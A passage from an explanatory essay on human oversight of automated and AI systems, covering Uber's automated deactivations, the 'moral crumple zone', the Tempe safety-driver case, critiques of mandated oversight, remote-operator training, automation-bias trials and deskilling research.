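In 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case about deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently.

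Uber disputes part of this, saying in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that it never automated permanent deactivations and that the temporary suspensions were usually brief. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and that no court has given a final ruling. If the regulator is right, Uber could have avoided these violations only by adding real reviewers. More people doing the kind of review the appeal court examined would not have been enough.

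### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

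One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes while relying on a misleading indicator that someone else had designed.

Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand without reliable speed readings. The EDPS quotes Elish's comment that people do badly when they "must jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

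Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes someone who is blamed for a failure despite having little control over it. Both conditions are necessary, so the term doesn't cover a powerless supervisor whom nobody blames or a careless one who had full control. A doctor who signs a note containing an interpreter's mistake had no way of noticing it, so the case would fit Elish's description very well if the hospital then blamed the doctor alone.

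### The prosecution of the Tempe safety driver

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the pedestrian's death. In September 2020 prosecutors announced a negligent homicide charge against the safety driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, but neither the company nor any of its managers faced criminal charges.

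There is a good case for holding the safety driver responsible. She would have had time to react if she had been watching the road, and she knew that Uber banned phones. Her phone was streaming a show and she often looked down towards it, so her attention did not merely drift. The pedestrian had no say in the test and depended on the safety driver to do her job. If the law excused such conduct because the employer had also been careless, safety drivers would have less reason to follow the rules.

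The case against blaming her alone rests on Uber's decisions, such as removing the second person from the car and rarely checking the video of its drivers. Her lawyers also said she had been listening to the show while looking at work messages on another phone, which would mean the distraction came partly from her job. The NTSB, however, concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

The safety driver fits only part of Elish's description. Prosecutors blamed her for not watching the road, which she had considerable control over. She had no control over the braking software, the staffing or the lack of checks, yet she was the only person convicted. The blame was therefore more incomplete than misplaced. Prosecuting her did not rule out holding Uber to account, but the criminal case left the company's decisions largely unexamined.

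The outcome was also milder than the original charge suggested. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so her conviction did not require proof that she caused the death. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much Uber's design reduced her responsibility.

A safety driver who watched the road but missed a hazard after two monotonous hours would be a much clearer moral crumple zone. Punishing that person would do little to prevent the next crash, because people cannot avoid every lapse of attention. Drivers can choose to put a phone away, so courts and employers should treat the two cases differently. Video and phone records like those investigators used in Tempe can help tell them apart.

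### Green's argument against mandated oversight

If supervisors often lack authority and then take the blame, laws that require human oversight may do more harm than good. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 such policies, Green argues as follows:

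1. People are unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect of them.
2. The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.
3. Governments should therefore rely on institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

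People who supervise automated systems often fail to catch mistakes. Most doctors in Biro's simulation missed errors in drafted messages, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. But call workers in Allegheny County often departed from risk scores that were wrongly low, which suggests that people can catch mistakes and that their performance depends on conditions an employer can change, such as access to independent records.

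The claim also depends on what people are supposed to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, and working with it well enough that the two outperform either alone. Caseworkers who make average results worse have failed at the last and most demanding level, but such workers might still be able to take over when the software breaks down. Green's point holds in a weaker form. People often fail at oversight, and a law that merely puts a person in the process does not give them the time, information or power to succeed.

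Second, if such a law leads officials to believe that a person will catch the errors, they have less reason to fix the software or ask whether to use it at all. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

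Removing the requirement for human involvement would not necessarily remove the flawed system. An agency might run the same software with nobody checking it, as the Dutch regulator says Uber did. People can also enforce a legal requirement in court. Three drivers won their case against Uber in Amsterdam because the law required human involvement and the court found that Uber's was symbolic.

Green could reply that the same case shows how easily a weak safeguard reassures people. The district court accepted Uber's description of its reviewers, and the drivers had to appeal to get a closer look. Most people who lose an account or a benefit will never appeal. A survey of policies cannot show whether these laws legitimise more bad systems than they stop. Researchers would need to compare which systems agencies adopt, and how well they test them, in places with and without such a requirement.

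The advantage of Green's proposal is that it requires evidence before anyone gets hurt. Its main difficulty is that some of the best evidence comes from real use, since a simulation cannot fully reproduce a caseworker's queue or a doctor's inbox. Waiting for proof also delays improvement if the system is better than current practice, as AI-supported mammography appears to be in Sweden. Decisions by unaided officials rarely have to pass a comparable test, so a strict rule could keep a bad process in place when a better one is available.

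A staged introduction would solve much of this problem. An agency could first run the software without acting on its output, then let reviewers use it on a limited number of cases that include planted errors, and expand its use only if the reviewers catch enough of those errors. The evidence required should depend on the possible harm, so a tool that stops someone's benefits needs much more than one that sorts post. Public approval serves another purpose, because testing reviewers cannot settle whether a government should make a particular kind of prediction about people.

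The evidence suggests that human oversight of algorithms sometimes works, but that nobody can tell in advance whether it will. The proposal to require agencies to prove that their oversight works makes more sense in that situation than it would if people were unable to oversee algorithms at all. In that case, the requirement would amount to a ban.

EU law requires only part of what Green recommends. The Platform Work Directive requires companies to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, but these evaluations take place after the system is in use. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to recommend that employers test supervisors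 with planted errors before relying on their oversight.

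## Training, selection and keeping skills

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but it sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test, so each employer has to decide what to teach. Supervisors need to know the subject, the errors their system tends to make, the procedure for intervening, and their own tendency to defer to its advice.

### What a supervisor has to know

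Knowledge of the subject usually comes from earlier training or work. A doctor knows which doses are dangerous, and a licensed driver should know what a school bus's flashing lights mean. But expertise offers limited protection against AI errors. In the mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

Supervisors who know which errors a system tends to make can look for them even where it has flagged nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary screening.

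Staff can't easily learn a system's error rates from their own cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse might notice the false alarms but could not count the missed patients across a whole hospital. The employer has to measure such errors, tell staff about them, and repeat both steps whenever the software changes.

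To intervene, staff need to know which control to use, whom to tell and how to confirm that the message arrived. They can learn most of this through drills. Confirming receipt matters because people can miss messages. In Baltimore County, a principal apparently missed the one cancelling a false gun alarm.

The tendency to defer is probably the hardest to train away, and people defer to human experts as well as machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Teaching people to distrust computers therefore addresses only part of the problem. The review sensibly recommends forming a view before looking at the system's advice, though its author presents the benefit as a hypothesis.

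### What remote vehicle companies require

Remote assistance is a good place to compare requirements because seven companies described theirs in letters to Senator Markey.

| Company | Hiring rules | Before live work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | Performance measures; investigation of errors |
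| May Mobility | US licence and remote operations experience | Multi-day course, scored simulations, then supervised work with real vehicles | Managers observe shifts and turn poorly handled sessions into simulations |
| Motional | Background check | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised training | Regular further training |
| Nuro | US licence and clean record | Structured qualification programme | Performance monitoring |
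| Tesla | US licence held for three years, clean record | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases with a pass mark | Random audits; coaching for staff with gaps in knowledge |
| Waymo | Licence, five years' clean record, colour-vision and spatial tests | Simulations of recorded events and a certification test for each type of request | Monthly coaching; retraining and recertification every six months |
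| Zoox | Licence, driving-record check, computer and communication skills | Training based on state rules and industry recommendations | Tests and audits; extra training for new tools or service areas |

Only Motional gave the length of its whole programme, which is roughly 60 days. That is about three times as long as Uber's three-week course for safety drivers, or about four times if Motional counts only working days.

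Waymo matches its training to the task. An agent who can check whether a car's seats are clean needs a separate certificate to suggest a path around an obstacle, so new agents can start with simple work. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before returning. This rule protects passengers but also gives agents a reason not to report errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora, by contrast, promises not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns.

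In Aurora's letter, Interiano explains that requiring a licence lets the company check applicants' driving records. A licence shows that someone can drive from inside a car, but a remote assistant has to interpret a street through cameras. Waymo's tests of colour vision and spatial recognition are more relevant to that work. Its agents in the Philippines need a valid licence recognised there, and the company trains them in local road rules.

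These requirements show what companies put into training, but not how well staff perform afterwards. Several companies test their staff, but none published pass rates or error rates. Waymo disclosed that 45% of its agents take a random drug and alcohol test every three months, but it did not disclose how often agents give wrong answers. Passing a test may not prevent mistakes, since the agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus had presumably passed the relevant one.

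Waymo could learn more from its retraining by testing agents before each six-monthly course as well as after it. Low scores beforehand would suggest that six months is too long to wait. If agents still scored well, the company could spend the course time on tasks they found harder.

### Rules in California and Switzerland

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they include licensing qualifications for remote staff, and permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The state already had some control over these jobs. Zoox had told Markey in March that its training met a California requirement, and Nuro said the DMV reviewed its California-based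 assistants before adding them to its permits.

The same rules also set performance standards. Companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order. An inspector can check both by timing the responses. Training requirements are harder to judge by results, because a company can deliver every required lesson and still employ people who misread a street scene. California could add a test that requires employees to reach a minimum score on recorded street scenes that the companies have not seen before.

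Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since March 2025, requires an operator in the country to monitor driverless vehicles in real time. The Federal Roads Office has since published a research report on minimum requirements for remote operation, and Sauvain interviews its project leaders in *When no one is behind the wheel*. They distinguish monitoring, assistance and remote driving because each needs different skills. For all three, they recommend simulated emergencies, lessons on the law and on handling stress, a final certificate and regular recertification. They said that Switzerland had no standard training required by law.

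The Swiss project also used exercises that could serve as an exam. Operators steered vehicles remotely through a slalom and into parking spaces despite network delays. They found delays of up to 850 milliseconds workable at 6 km/h or less. At 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds they could still manoeuvre but had to concentrate harder. An examiner could set new operators the same course and count the markers they hit, which would be a better measure of their skill than hours of training attended.

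### Whether training changes behaviour

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors with AI training would resist wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the rest, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

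| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores ran from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These averages understate the harm because only half the cases in the second group contained errors. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the gap on the faulty ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than many supervisors get.

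The trial does not show that the course was useless. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken it, and doctors without the training might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors, all of whom had also had AI training. Measuring the effect of a course requires randomly choosing who takes it.

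Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, compared two ways of training 24 people to run a simulated process-control plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some trainees were only told that the software could be wrong, while others saw it fail. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the plant's readings before accepting a diagnosis, but still not all the ones they should have.

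The type of failure people experience in training also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, gave 45 people three and a half hours of training in a similar simulation. One group used reliable software, another used software that missed faults, and a third used software that misdiagnosed them. In a test a week later, the group whose software had missed faults was very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. The groups' levels of trust converged during the test, so a single training session may not have a lasting effect.

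These results suggest that people learn more from experiencing errors than from hearing about them, if the training includes the kinds of errors they will meet at work. A doctor who reviews AI-drafted notes should practise on drafts with missing symptoms as well as wrong doses. The evidence is indirect, because the plant experiments did not involve doctors or AI chatbots, and checking more readings does not guarantee a better decision. Some medical schools are trying to combine lectures with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a chatbot in a purpose-built exercise.

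### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Training also wears off if people rarely use what they learned. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice on which human intervention depends. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators had once controlled the process by hand:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong.
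2. The operator then faces an unusual and difficult situation, which may demand more skill than the old job did.
3. Manual skills decline without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need.
4. Someone who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process and needs time to build one.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

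Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which the next generation would not have. Remote assistance similarly benefits today from skills that recruits learned by driving. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, and Tesla prefers applicants with ride-hailing experience. If driverless vehicles replace many of those driving jobs, fewer recruits will have that background.

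Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift and having them practice in a simulator. A simulator can reproduce only the faults that someone has foreseen, so operators also need general methods for working out what has gone wrong.

### Finding polyps with and without AI

Colonoscopy provides a partial test of Bainbridge's argument. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

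In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

The main objection is that the study was observational and compared two periods. Patients may have differed between the periods in ways the researchers did not measure, or detection may vary with the season. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never started using AI. Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts. The result is a good reason to monitor doctors' performance, but it does not establish that AI caused a loss of skill.

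A Norwegian trial found no clear decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
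| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. But the data for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would matter to patients. The less experienced doctors did their final colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

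The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI for some patients when researchers examined their unaided work, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss matters for supervisors, though, because a system in daily use can fail without warning.

Neither study fully tests Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors kept handling the camera and examining the bowel. The Polish doctors each still performed about 11 colonoscopies a month without AI. If their decline was real, they seem more likely to have got used to waiting for the AI's marks than to have forgotten their skills. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. The loss could be much greater among people who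 stop doing a task altogether.

AI might also help people acquire skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in ability could easily explain the result.

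Regular sessions without AI would keep doctors in practice and show whether their performance was declining. But patients in those sessions would lose the benefit of the AI. In the trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI detected an adenoma in about 14 more people in every 100. Having doctors mark recorded examinations without AI would avoid that harm, but it would not give them practice at moving the camera.

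### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

People also need a reason to keep using their skills. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching classes and marking exercises, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on the assistant's behaviour in at least five conversations a week. One researcher attended the tutors' weekly meetings, and the team ran two workshops and four rounds of questionnaires.

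In the first meetings, tutors saw value in improving the assistant, but they mentioned the reviewing less and less as the term went on. They could manage the workload and had plenty of freedom in how they worked, but they were bothered by the repetition and by not knowing whether their comments had any effect. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because it did not feel like helping students. Even with practice, only one tutor's sense of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, and for some it fell.

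In week 9, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose conversations by features such as length, save them for later, discuss them on a shared page and message students. Tutors also received comments on their own feedback. The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments. Tutors particularly valued choosing conversations and sharing them with colleagues, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards.

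The new interface could not give the tutors' comments a lasting effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left tutors unsure whether their work mattered. The tutors also had not agreed on how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Tutors can see such disagreements on a shared page, but someone in charge of the course has to settle them.

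Contact with students remained limited too, because the conversations were anonymous and students could not reply to messages. Removing the anonymity would make the work more personal, but it would show tutors what each student had asked the AI.

The study is too small to show that these problems are common, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Several tutors liked learning from the assistant's answers, which could make their judgement less independent of the assistant.

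### Keeping competent staff

Employers who let the work become dull or pointless may lose their most capable staff, who usually have the best alternatives. In the earlier paper on exam marking, Faas and colleagues draw on research that connects varied, meaningful work with motivation and long-term job satisfaction, and satisfied staff are likely to stay longer. But there is little direct evidence on how long supervisors of AI systems stay. The tutor study did not examine whether anyone left because of the reviewing, and none of the seven vehicle companies disclosed its staff turnover.

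Losing staff is expensive when training takes months. Suppose a company employs 300 remote assistants and trains each new one for 60 days. If 10% leave every year, it needs 30 replacements and 1,800 days of training. If 40% leave, those figures rise to 120 and 7,200, and far more of the people on duty will be new to the job.

Pay and promotion can help keep skilled staff. Aurora's remote assistants are eligible for bonuses and company shares. At Waymo, the most experienced agents can join the team that handles collisions and emergencies. That team works only in the United States, so this promotion is of little use to agents in the Philippines.

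Combining supervision with other work could help people stay and keep their skills. The tutors still met students in their classes, which may be why they minded the lack of contact in reviewing less at first. Remote assistants could spend one day a week in test vehicles, where they would practise driving and see the software's mistakes firsthand. The company would need about 25% more assistants to keep the same number at their desks, but lower turnover might offset part of the cost.
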